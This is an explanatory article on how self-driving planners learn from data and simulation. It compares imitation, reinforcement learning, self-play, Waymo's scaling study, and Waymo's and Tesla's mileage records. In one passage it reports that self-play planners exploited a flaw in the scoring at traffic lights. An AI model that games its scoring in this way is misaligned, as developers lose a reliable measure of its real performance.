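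*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the simulated traffic followed a rule similar to the planner's, which may have given the planner an unfair advantage. That can't fully explain the result, because the rule still beat the best purely learned planner, 76 to 73, when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

Newer open-loop tests can predict closed-loop driving better than older ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that distance from the human's path still doesn't predict it. Among seven planners, the one with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect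 agreement). The rankings differed most for a very cautious planner, which lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly. Eight planners is a small sample, and both tests were run on computers rather than on roads.

### Practice against a score

Reinforcement learning addresses drift by training the planner on the situations that its own driving produces, including the bad ones. The planner drives in a simulator, receives a score for what happens and adjusts its driving to score higher.

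*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), by researchers at Waymo and Google, was an early large-scale test of this. It used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The researchers ranked the segments by difficulty, using a classifier trained on human labels to predict whether a planner would crash or nearly crash. Their method, BC-SAC, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on a simple score that penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. Imitation was meant to teach the rest of normal driving. They compared BC-SAC with plain imitation, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a form of imitation that also trains closed-loop. The results below are for planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data, where a failure means a collision or leaving the road.

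| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning cut failures on the hardest scenes by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes, the combination did slightly worse, though the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance. Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerves and abrupt acceleration because the score didn't penalize them.

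The other road users in this simulator replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. In 15 of a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, another road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Some of these collisions would presumably not have happened if the other drivers could brake. So the 2022 result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a planner could get better at handling rare and dangerous scenes by practising on human recordings in a simulator, without any new driving.

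Apple researchers later dropped the human recordings altogether. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. They have different destinations and behave differently, so some drive cautiously and a few run red lights. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. The network then beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, two of them built from real recorded traffic. In one of those it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

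This is AlphaZero's method applied to driving, and AlphaZero was the example Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted with self-driving cars. For planning, at least, a driving system can practise almost as freely as a chess program. But the simulator gave Gigaflow the positions and speeds of nearby road users with a little noise added, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors. All the tests also took place in simulation.

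Chess also has complete rules, while the traffic in self-play driving consists of copies of the learner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that longer self-play training did not by itself make planners safe among cars that drive by a different rule, though it credits Gigaflow's varied driving styles with largely solving this. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes self-play planners built by a team hoping to deploy one in Tartu, Estonia. They performed worse than Gigaflow, ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the scoring at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

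Two other projects from 2026 addressed the gap between self-play and real driving. Rowe and colleagues extended self-play to camera input with an updated version of DAgger. A teacher network learned by self-play from exact positions, then corrected a student network that received only simple rendered images. After they adapted the student's vision to real images, the student scored 38.5 on a realistic closed-loop benchmark, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human paths. Each completed only about half of its route on average, so neither was close to ready for the road.

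*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a planner trained by self-play on 100 maps had at-fault collisions in 28.9% of test scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut that to 16.8%, while self-play on 10,000 maps with no human driving cut it to 3.2%, so variety of roads mattered more than the demonstrations.

### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence on how much a planner gains from more data comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looked for a scaling law, a measured pattern in how error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Researchers had found such laws for language models, but it wasn't obvious that driving would behave the same way.

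Their model receives five seconds of traffic history and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users, including the car itself. It builds each path from short jumps, picking each one from a fixed list of "motion tokens", as a language model picks its next word. Each road user gets one token every half second, or 22 in total. Each new token depends on everyone's earlier tokens, so a predicted driver can slow down for a predicted pedestrian. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to what the road users did.

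The dataset holds 59.8 million half-minute recordings from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and elsewhere. Baniodeh and colleagues report its size as 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. Their abstract rounds the hours to 500,000, which may come from multiplying the number of recordings by their length (498,000 hours). They cut the recordings into 541 million training examples of 16 seconds each, starting a new one every 1.5 seconds. Neighbouring examples therefore share 14.5 of their 16 seconds, so the dataset contains much less independent experience than 541 million non-overlapping examples would.

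Baniodeh and colleagues describe the loss with the formula

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training examples. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the cost of having too small a model and shrinks as N grows. The third is the cost of too few examples and shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the task.

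Training a larger model or using more examples takes more computing, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size against the number of examples. To find the best balance, the researchers trained 84 models, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. It was higher for models that were too small and for models so large that they could process only a few examples. The best model size grew as computing to the power 0.63 (±0.08), and the best number of examples as computing to the power 0.44 (±0.06).

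Ten times the computing therefore requires about 4.3 times the parameters (10^0.63) and about 2.75 times the examples (10^0.44). A hundred times the computing requires about 18 times the parameters and 7.6 times the examples. These estimates have considerable uncertainty. For a tenfold increase in computing, the range is roughly 3.5 to 5.1 for parameters and 2.4 to 3.2 for examples.

At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it was trained on many more examples. This suggests that data matters more for driving than for language, although model size grows faster than data here, which might suggest the opposite. Baniodeh and colleagues take the small size partly as a sign that driving needs a lot of data, because most recordings show routine driving, such as going straight, and the model has to get through many of them to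 meet the less common manoeuvres. They also suggest that driving may simply require less stored knowledge than language, in which case a small model would be enough for reasons that have little to do with data. A small model is also convenient because it has to run quickly in a car.

They also found that a small model could compete with a larger one if it used more computing while driving to sample more possible futures. Past a certain point, running the larger model was a better use of that computing.

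### The curve bends towards a floor

In the Waymo study, improvement slowed at the largest budgets. Adding a constant to the scaling law made it fit the results much better, which means the loss was approaching a floor rather than falling indefinitely, as it would under a pure scaling law.

Nobody knows what causes the floor. Some of it may come from behaviour that is impossible to predict, since no amount of data will let a planner foresee that the driver ahead will suddenly decide to stop for petrol. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect the study's own limits: a finite dataset, heavily overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions instead of full sensor data. The cause matters for learning dependence because more miles of any kind will not lower a floor set by unpredictability. New miles would help if the cause is repetitive data, and better sensor inputs would help without any new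 miles if the cause is the simplified scenes.

Perception, the task of finding objects in sensor data, may improve less predictably with scale. *STELLAR* (2026) found that larger datasets and more computing still improved its models, but without the strong regularity seen in language models. It attributes this to errors in automatically generated labels and to the similarity of driving data, even between separate recordings. Another million miles on similar streets may therefore improve perception less than expected, whether a person or a computer is driving.

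### Better predictions also meant fewer simulated failures

Open-loop tests have a poor record, so a falling loss might have meant little for driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave each model a route and let it drive in simulated 30-second scenes. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, and others could react. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths, chose a representative one with some preference for making progress, and followed it until the next sample.

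Failures fell steadily as training compute grew, much as the loss did. The apparent conflict with Dauner and colleagues arises because they compared planners of quite different designs, while Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design. As Wang and colleagues point out, a lower open-loop error can be a good sign within a family of models and still be useless for choosing between families.

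"Failure" also has an unusual meaning here. A model failed if it caused a collision or if it got significantly further, or significantly less far, along the route than the human driver had. Because the count combines crashes with differences in pace, a drop in failures doesn't imply an equal drop in crashes. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's summary for the public, concludes that more data and computing can improve real-world performance, and that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". But in the study itself, Baniodeh and colleagues write that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for closed-loop failures, and none of their tests took place on a road.

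The study also can't show much about rare events. The hypothetical car from earlier fails in a thousand kinds of situation, each occurring once in ten million miles. A random 5.6 million miles would contain only about 430 of the thousand kinds, and about 320 of those would appear just once. The researchers filtered their recordings for interesting scenes, so the data may include more of these situations than a random sample would. But a model could get every one of them wrong and its average loss would barely change.

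### A human drove every mile

For the deployment argument, the most important fact about the study is that it used only demonstrations by safety drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues excluded every mile on which the car drove itself, fully or partly, even with a person supervising. The planners still improved predictably as computing increased more than a hundredfold.

A company can collect data like this without asking anyone to trust its software. Two hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 5.6 million miles in 280 days. That distance is modest for Waymo, whose cars had driven 20 million supervised miles by January 2020. So neither caution about driverless cars nor the permits for them prevented companies from collecting data at this scale.

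A much larger scale could change the economics. A thousand times the computing would require about 21 times the data, or some 117 million miles, if the dataset suits the largest computing budget in the study, the exponents continue to hold and every new example requires new driving. These are all rough assumptions. At the dataset's average speed of 12.5 miles an hour, that's more than nine million hours of paid driving. Driverless taxis would supply those miles while collecting fares, and a carmaker could get them from its customers' driving. The savings are a good reason to want a large fleet, but they would apply even if driverless miles were no more useful than others for training the planner.

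### Learning from everyone else on the road

A car also records the drivers around it, who provide training data without being paid. In *Learning from All Vehicles*, Chen and Krähenbühl (2022) trained a planner on the behaviour of every vehicle that a car observed. The planner beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on a public closed-loop simulation benchmark.

Baniodeh and colleagues estimated how useful this kind of data is. They trained models on recordings with the recording car's own path removed, then tested how well the models predicted that car's movements. The models did reasonably well and improved with more computing at a similar rate to models trained on the full data. Ten miles of recordings without the car's path were about as useful as two to three miles with it.

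It takes a lot of observed driving to replace a little driving by the company's own cars, but observed driving could be far cheaper to collect. It might also help a planner prepare for a city where the company has never operated. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that all the recordings came from Waymo's own cars. The observed drivers were therefore on the same streets, at the same moments, as the car whose driving the models had to predict. The study didn't test recordings from dashboard cameras or other companies' sensors, which might be less useful.

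### Waymo's case for driverless miles

Waymo says that manual driving data is no longer enough. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges that the company used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving data, but says that its driverless mileage has since far exceeded its manual mileage. It also says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver can replicate what a car encounters when it is fully in charge. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) repeats this claim and adds that humans and simulations may smooth over novel situations without anyone noticing.

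Driverless cars may provide useful data that cars with a human driver can't. A test driver who takes over early cuts out the seconds the planner might have learned from. Recordings of human driving would also miss any pedestrians who act more boldly when the driver's seat is empty. The scaling study could not have detected such a gap, because its test scenes also came from human-driven cars.

But Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the data its rivals find hardest to get, and neither post reports how much better a planner becomes by training on driverless miles. Waymo's description of its training also suggests a narrower use for these miles. One loop trains the planner by reinforcement learning in simulation. In the other, software searches the driverless recordings for poor driving, Waymo generates better versions of what the car did, and the planner trains on those. The recordings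 reveal the planner's mistakes, but much of what it learns from is generated by computer, which is closer to discovery dependence than to learning dependence. Waymo could test the stronger claim by training one planner on a few million driverless miles and another on equally many manual miles from the same streets, then comparing how both handle scenes that driverless cars have encountered.

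## How do Waymo and Tesla gather data, and what has each achieved?

Tesla provides a rough check on Waymo's claim because it has spent a decade collecting supervised miles. Its customers drive millions of cars that can record their surroundings, and people have supervised nearly every mile its software has driven. Waymo has a few thousand cars and removed the human supervisor years before Tesla did. Waymo had 20 million supervised miles in January 2020, nine months before it opened a driverless service to the public. Tesla had somewhere between 6 and 8 billion when it first carried passengers without an employee in the car, in early 2026.

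### Waymo's few thousand cars

Waymo begins in a new city by mapping it in far more detail than a navigation app needs, down to the position of each kerb, lane line and traffic light. In its ten lessons from driverless driving, Waymo calls the map a "prior", a starting picture that the car checks against its sensors. If the map shows an open lane but the sensors detect a row of cones, the car follows the cones. The computer has more time to deal with the cones because it doesn't have to work out the rest of the junction from scratch. The map also helps when fog or a lorry hides the lane markings. Waymo's software updates the map as the fleet drives.

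Each Waymo car carries cameras, lidar and radar. The cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects, with millimetre precision by Waymo's account, and radar measures speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The overlap protects the car when one sensor fails, and it also reduces how much the software has to learn. A system with only cameras needs a great many examples before it can judge how far away a dark trailer is at night, whereas lidar measures the distance directly.

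Waymo's software used to consist of many separate models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect green lights. The company has merged them into a few large models, which it uses to train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car. In unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, a slower model trained with Google's Gemini interprets the images and passes hints to the faster system that drives the car. A separate safety program checks every path the main software proposes and intervenes if the path would break a traffic law or risk a collision.

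Waymo improves its software using recordings of its fleet's driving, along with complaints from riders and residents. A program called the Critic checks several million miles of recordings a week for dangerous, illegal or clumsy driving. Suppose a car waits for a full minute behind a parked delivery van because the software mistakes the van for the end of a queue. The Critic flags the wait, and other software labels the van, its hazard lights and the courier on the pavement. Waymo retrains its models on this case and others like it, tests the new version in simulation, puts it through a safety review and releases it to the fleet. The Critic then checks the fleet's new recordings.

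Waymo runs this system without a driver early on, but only within an area it has mapped and tested. A few suburbs contain fewer kinds of unusual situations than a whole country, so the software has less to learn before it can drive alone. But the cars are expensive, and they can't drive themselves to a town Waymo hasn't mapped.

### Tesla's millions of customers

Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars by the end of September 2026, according to 苏's (2026) report on its third-quarter results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Its driving software had 1.74 million active subscriptions, up from 1.48 million three months earlier. This count includes people who bought the software outright, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

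Tesla's software is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. *Article 39*, a safety dossier Tesla prepared for European regulators, describes eight cameras that cover every direction and another that watches the driver. If the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention, the car slows down and stops. Tesla does not use lidar or the kind of detailed maps that Waymo makes.

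Uploading all the video from eight cameras on millions of cars would be too expensive, so Tesla first selects clips inside the cars. Its engineers write small programs called triggers, which save a short clip when, for instance, the driver brakes hard or an object flickers in and out of detection. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team at the time, described 221 of these triggers in a 2021 talk. To build one training set, his team installed a network on customers' cars in "shadow mode", meaning its predictions didn't affect the driving. The triggers saved clips of its probable mistakes, and the team labelled them, retrained the network and sent the new version to the cars. After seven rounds, the team had a million clips of about ten seconds each.

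That comes to roughly 2,800 hours, less than a hundredth of the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study, and it came from a fleet that was already driving billions of miles a year. The set dates from 2021 and was used to train a network to judge the position and speed of objects, so Tesla presumably uses much more data now to train the whole system. Even so, its networks have trained on far less driving than its mileage total, which measures how much driving its triggers could search.

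The person at the wheel gives Tesla a second source of training data. While the person drives, the software can work out what it would have done, and Tesla can collect the moments when the two disagree. While FSD drives, the person disagrees by taking over, and the next few seconds show what they thought the car should be doing. This resembles DAgger, with customers as the experts who correct the learner, so in theory a supervised mile is more useful to Tesla than a mile driven entirely by a human. But the corrections vary in quality, because people take over when they are late, nervous, or want a different lane, as well as when the car is about to hit something.

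Since version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, a single neural network has turned camera images into driving commands. This end-to-end design replaced most of the driving rules that Tesla's engineers had written by hand. *Article 39* says the network learns to imitate good human driving, and gives this as one reason it doesn't fit European regulations, which are written for software that follows fixed rules. Waymo added the separate safety program because it considers a pure end-to-end network too opaque.

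Tesla releases new software widely while people still supervise it, and attempts driverless operation later. On its October 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that its taxis and its customers' cars run largely the same design (Statementdog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*), so what engineers learn from one should help the other. The commercial attraction is great because, if the software becomes good enough, an update could make millions of existing cars driverless.

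### Billions of supervised miles, millions of driverless ones

Waymo and Tesla each count their own miles. The Verge Today, EVMagz, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) tracked the growth in Waymo's published totals. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that Tesla's supervised total had passed 6 billion miles.

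| Company and kind of mile | Date | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, supervised | January 2020 | 20 million |
| Waymo, driverless | February 2023 | 1 million |
| Waymo, driverless | December 2023 | 7.1 million |
| Waymo, driverless | June 2024 | 22.2 million |
| Waymo, driverless | June 2025 | 96 million |
| Waymo, driverless | September 2025 | 127 million |
| Waymo, driverless | December 2025 | 170.7 million |
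| Waymo, driverless | June 2026 | 271.3 million |
| Tesla, supervised by customers | October 2025 | 6 billion |
| Tesla, supervised by customers | Early 2026 | 8 billion |
| Tesla, driverless | July 2026 | 380,000 |
| Tesla, driverless | Early September 2026 | 1 million |
| Tesla, driverless | End of September 2026 | About 2 million |

Tesla's customers added 2 billion supervised miles in roughly four months, or about 500 million a month. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million driverless miles a month in the spring of 2026. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would come up about 50 times a month for Tesla's customers and fewer than twice for Waymo. This is the best reason to think that the number of miles matters. The argument holds only if the trigger for saving data fires at the right moment and the driver hasn't already steered around the problem.

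Many of Tesla's miles are also easy highway miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, cites Tesla's own reports as showing that 42% of FSD miles were off the highway in October 2026, up from 36% a year earlier. At that share, FSD would still cover about 200 million miles a month on ordinary streets, about twelve times Waymo's total on all roads.

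*Article 39* counts nearly 2 billion miles driven with Tesla's FSD in 2025, while Nasdaq has reported 4.25 billion. The smaller number may leave out some cars or countries, and the larger one fits better with how fast the total was growing by the end of the year.

State records provide a partial check on Waymo's mileage figures. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* found that driverless taxis in the state were carrying passengers for nearly 5 million miles a month by September 2025. Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles a month that summer. That figure covers all its cities and includes miles driven without passengers, so the two figures are at least compatible.

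Waymo's growth slowed in 2026. Its fleet drove about 44 million driverless miles in the fourth quarter of 2025, 50 million in the first quarter of 2026 and just under 51 million in the second. These figures may omit some miles, because Waymo's 2026 safety analysis covered only five of the areas it serves. Waymo also suspended freeway trips for six weeks that year. A fleet's growth can slow for reasons that have little to do with what its software can learn.

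### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. Each car carried an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop it. Musk expected the service to reach half the American population by the end of that year, The Standard reports. In October he still expected to remove the safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of the year and to operate in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Tesla missed all of these targets.

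On the same call, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, reported more than 250,000 miles in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat. Those miles were still supervised, by a monitor in the passenger seat. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) estimates that Tesla had covered about 800,000 miles in Austin by February 2026. By then Tesla had begun to remove the monitors. According to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, an employee at first followed in another car.

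Tesla started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a human driver that summer. By July, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, of which only 380,000, or 15%, were without a monitor in the car.

Tesla's mileage then rose fast, reaching a total of one million driverless miles on about September 3 and almost two million by the end of the month. In the week ending October 18, its taxis drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, where Waymo averaged 406,000 a week, and Musk declared that it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Waymo average was for April to June, because Waymo publishes its figures about three months late. Across the country, Tesla drove 558,000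 driverless miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did across its whole network.

Tesla's service was also more limited than the list of cities suggests. The Standard found that it often covered only outlying areas. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a ten-minute trip in September took one passenger 70 minutes because the taxis could not use highways. In October the cars ran from six in the morning until midnight, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief.

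The car on that slow trip was a Cybercab, a two-door taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla had introduced in Austin on September 3. 苏 reports that federal regulators sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the car met safety standards, and gave it until October 30 to answer. By early December the Cybercab was also operating in Dallas, and Tesla planned to bring it to Miami on December 10. Tesla's taxi fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles by a volunteer count, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Waymo had 3,500 in June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026).

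The 10 million miles in Kothari's title come from a Tesla post on December 2, which did not make clear whether the total included miles with a monitor or a driver. DoNews gives the equivalent of 3.1 million miles up to October 18. If all 10 million were driverless, the taxis would have averaged more than a million miles a week after that, about twice their best week until then. This is possible, since growth of 18% a week would have been enough and Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth in the autumn. But the service had also driven more than 2 million paid miles with a person on board by July, and including those would make the figure much easier to reach.

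Tesla chose to keep monitors in its Austin taxis for more than six months, even though Texas has light regulation. Axios blames regulation for holding the company back, which may be true in California but doesn't explain the monitors in Austin.

### Remote assistance

Both companies employ remote workers to help the cars. If a Waymo car can't determine whether it may drive between two rows of cones, for example, it sends pictures and a question to a worker, who answers or suggests a path. The car's software still controls the driving and can reject the suggestion.

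Tesla's remote workers sometimes intervene more directly. Motorhead counted five interventions by them in crash reports that federal regulators released, and argues that these cast doubt on the company's claim to have reached Level 4. Five crash reports are poor evidence for this, because they leave out every remote intervention that ended without a crash and every mile on which nobody intervened. A Level 4 car may stop safely and ask for help, but it can't rely on someone watching a screen to brake for it, even if nobody is inside.

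Remote workers complicate the mileage totals, because a mile counts as driverless however many people are watching from an office. A company with one remote watcher per car would have moved the safety driver out of the vehicle without making the software more capable. The number of cars per remote worker and how often each car needs help would be better measures of progress than whether the driver's seat is empty. Requests for help are also useful training data, because each one identifies a scene the software couldn't resolve.

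### Musk's two thresholds

Musk has twice estimated how many miles self-driving would take. In July 2016, in his second "master plan" for Tesla, he expected that worldwide regulatory approval would take about 6 billion miles. He added that the fleet was learning from just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, it would have reached 6 billion in 2,000 days, in January 2022, but the fleet was growing quickly, so it must have reached that total sooner. If only miles driven with FSD engaged count, Tesla passed 6 billion in October 2025.

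Worldwide approval did not come on either date. By October 2026 the software was available in only nine EU countries, and a human still had to supervise it. American regulators had never asked for anything close to 6 billion miles.

The second threshold was about learning rather than permission, which the first had covered. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because the real world has so many rare situations. EVXL reports that he told an audience in Davos the same month that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem". The two claims are hard to reconcile because Tesla's total was still below 8 billion miles or only just reaching it.

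At 500 million miles a month, the total would have passed 10 billion by about June 2026. The scale on Tesla's second-quarter chart runs to 12 billion, which is consistent with that estimate. Customers still had to supervise their cars after that point. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promised them in October that they would have unsupervised driving the following year.

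The taxis give the theory some support. Tesla's driverless mileage rose sharply in August and September, soon after the probable date of the 10-billionth mile. But Tesla was running driverless taxis in three Texan cities before then, so it didn't need to reach that threshold to start. Other changes at about the same time could also explain the faster growth. Tesla more than doubled the computing power at its Texas site in the first half of 2026, measured by electricity use, and it started making the Cybercab. It may also have decided to accept more risk.

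There is little reason to expect a threshold. The error in Waymo's scaling study fell smoothly, with no sudden improvement at a particular size. On such a curve, going from 6 billion miles to 10 billion, a two-thirds increase in data, brings a modest gain. A company's software can still become good enough to release, but when that happens depends on the standard the company sets as well as on the miles. A prediction that moves from 6 billion miles to 10 billion after the first number has passed is also hard to refute.

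### Quantity against kind

Tesla's record is strong evidence that a huge number of supervised miles doesn't by itself produce a driverless car. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-2025, after Tesla had accumulated billions of such miles, volunteers logging their own drives recorded a critical takeover about every 340 miles on the latest FSD version. The figure is rough because the volunteers were self-selected and judged for themselves which takeovers were critical. But at that rate, a taxi driving 150 miles a day would need a critical takeover two or three times a week, and the true rate would have to be hundreds of times lower for it to be sensible to leave the driver's seat empty.

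Waymo must have developed the software behind its early lead almost entirely through supervised driving and simulation, because it had driven only about 65,000 driverless miles by September 2020, the month before it opened its Phoenix service to everyone. Tesla also developed the software for its first driverless taxis through supervised driving. Neither company needed many driverless miles to begin carrying passengers without a driver, which counts heavily against the strongest version of learning dependence. Driverless miles may still have been necessary for Waymo's later growth from one suburb to more than a dozen cities. The mileage totals can't show whether they were, because better software and more driverless miles arrived together and each makes the other easier to get.

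The gap between Waymo's 20 million supervised miles and Tesla's several billion probably has more to do with the cars. Waymo's software gets distances from lidar and the street layout from a map. Tesla's software has to learn to infer both from video, and it has to work on roads all over the country, whereas Waymo could start with the wide, dry streets of Chandler. Tesla's task is harder, so it should take more data. Tesla may have needed billions of miles because it did without lidar and maps. If so, the extra data allowed it to use a cheaper car and cover a larger operating domain, though it has yet to remove the driver in most of that domain.

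The computer in the car also matters, and Tesla's older and newer cars can be compared while the company and its data stay much the same. The older cars have a less powerful computer, AI3, and can't run the full version 14 of FSD. In 2026 Tesla gave them a "lite" version, made by training a smaller network to copy the full one. Lambert reports that on the October earnings call, Tesla's executives skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading those cars. Although many of Tesla's miles came from cars with the old computer, more miles had not made that computer sufficient for the newest software.

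The two companies also accept different levels of risk, so the dates of their first driverless rides are a poor measure of ability. Waymo ran cars without test drivers for three years before it opened the Phoenix service to the public. Tesla began removing monitors from its taxis about seven months after it started carrying passengers. The gap between them would look larger if Tesla were more cautious or Waymo were bolder, even if neither company's software changed. Crash records, which a later section examines, are a better guide than launch dates, but Tesla has far fewer driverless miles to judge.

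The strongest evidence for Waymo's approach is its 271 million driverless miles and more than half a million rides a week, far more than any other company in America. Waymo also describes trying to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". By the autumn of 2026 that claim looked too strong, because a descendant of Tesla's driver-assistance software was driving empty cars in six cities. Waymo has an interest in the claim, because its lidars, maps and head start would be worth much less if cameras and customers' miles were enough.

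Tesla can argue that it reached driverless operation with cameras and ordinary production cars, and that its driverless mileage is growing faster than Waymo's did at the same stage. In July its AI chief told investors that the first 380,000 driverless miles had brought "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo took about ten months to go from 1 million driverless miles to 7.1 million, while Tesla went from 1 million to about 3 million in six or seven weeks. Tesla's data doesn't account for all of this faster growth, because Tesla also started later, when much better AI methods were available to everyone, and it builds its own cars. Tesla's financial interest is even plainer than Waymo's. It sells FSD subscriptions, and Kothari notes that Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, depends partly on reaching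 10 million subscriptions and a million robotaxis.

New cities should eventually provide a better test than the totals. Tesla's customers have already driven in nearly every American city, whereas Waymo usually has to send its own cars first. If those supervised miles are as useful as Tesla says, its taxis should need much less local preparation and should soon cover whole metropolitan areas, including highways. Tesla began driverless service for the public in Tampa in July 2026 and Waymo did so at the start of September, so they will be learning the same streets at nearly the same time.

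## How far can simulation replace driving on roads?

Neither company will learn to drive in Tampa only by driving there. By February 2026, according to Waymo, its software had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, but the contrast holds only if simulated miles are a poor substitute for real ones. Narayanan has accepted that truly convincing simulations would be evidence against his view. Simulations are already fairly convincing for planning, and a planner can get nearly all of its practice in them. Simulated camera and lidar data have also improved quickly, though companies have published much less evidence of their accuracy. Developers still need to drive on real roads to check their simulators and to discover events that nobody thought to simulate.

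### Replaying a recording

The simplest simulator replays a recorded drive with new software controlling the car, while all other road users move as they did in the recording. Engineers can use it to test whether an update would have handled a recent near miss. Because the situation really happened, they don't need to check whether it is plausible.

Replaying a recorded drive becomes less realistic when the software drives differently from the original driver. The recorded traffic can't react and may run into the car, as in Lu and colleagues' tests. Camera recordings have a similar problem because they show the street only from where the original car was. If the simulated car moves two metres to the left, it needs images that the cameras didn't record.

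### Road users that react

Simulated drivers that react solve part of this problem. Many simulators control them with a simple rule, often a version of the car-following rule that beat a learned planner in Dauner and colleagues' tests. These drivers brake when someone pulls in front of them, but they don't hesitate, drift out of their lane or wave anyone through.

In *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), the original human driving scores 82 out of 100 overall on the nuPlan benchmark when rule-driven vehicles replace the real traffic. It scores only 86 on the component for at-fault collisions, although the real drivers presumably caused almost none. The simulated vehicles were in different places from the real ones, and the recorded car couldn't react to them. A planner that scores 94 on the same test therefore doesn't necessarily drive better than a person.

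Researchers can also train simulated drivers on recordings of real ones. Wu and colleagues say these models reproduce ordinary traffic well but are less suitable for training a planner. Most react little or not at all to the car under test, and they mainly behave in ordinary ways. They also inherit gaps in the recordings. Waymo's public dataset, for example, contains very few cyclists.

### A billion miles in under ten days

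Self-play uses no recorded behaviour, because every road user learns to drive at the same time. Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, is the strongest counter-example to the contrast with AlphaZero. Training in it covered 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles), nearly four times the driverless distance that Waymo's fleet had covered by June 2026.

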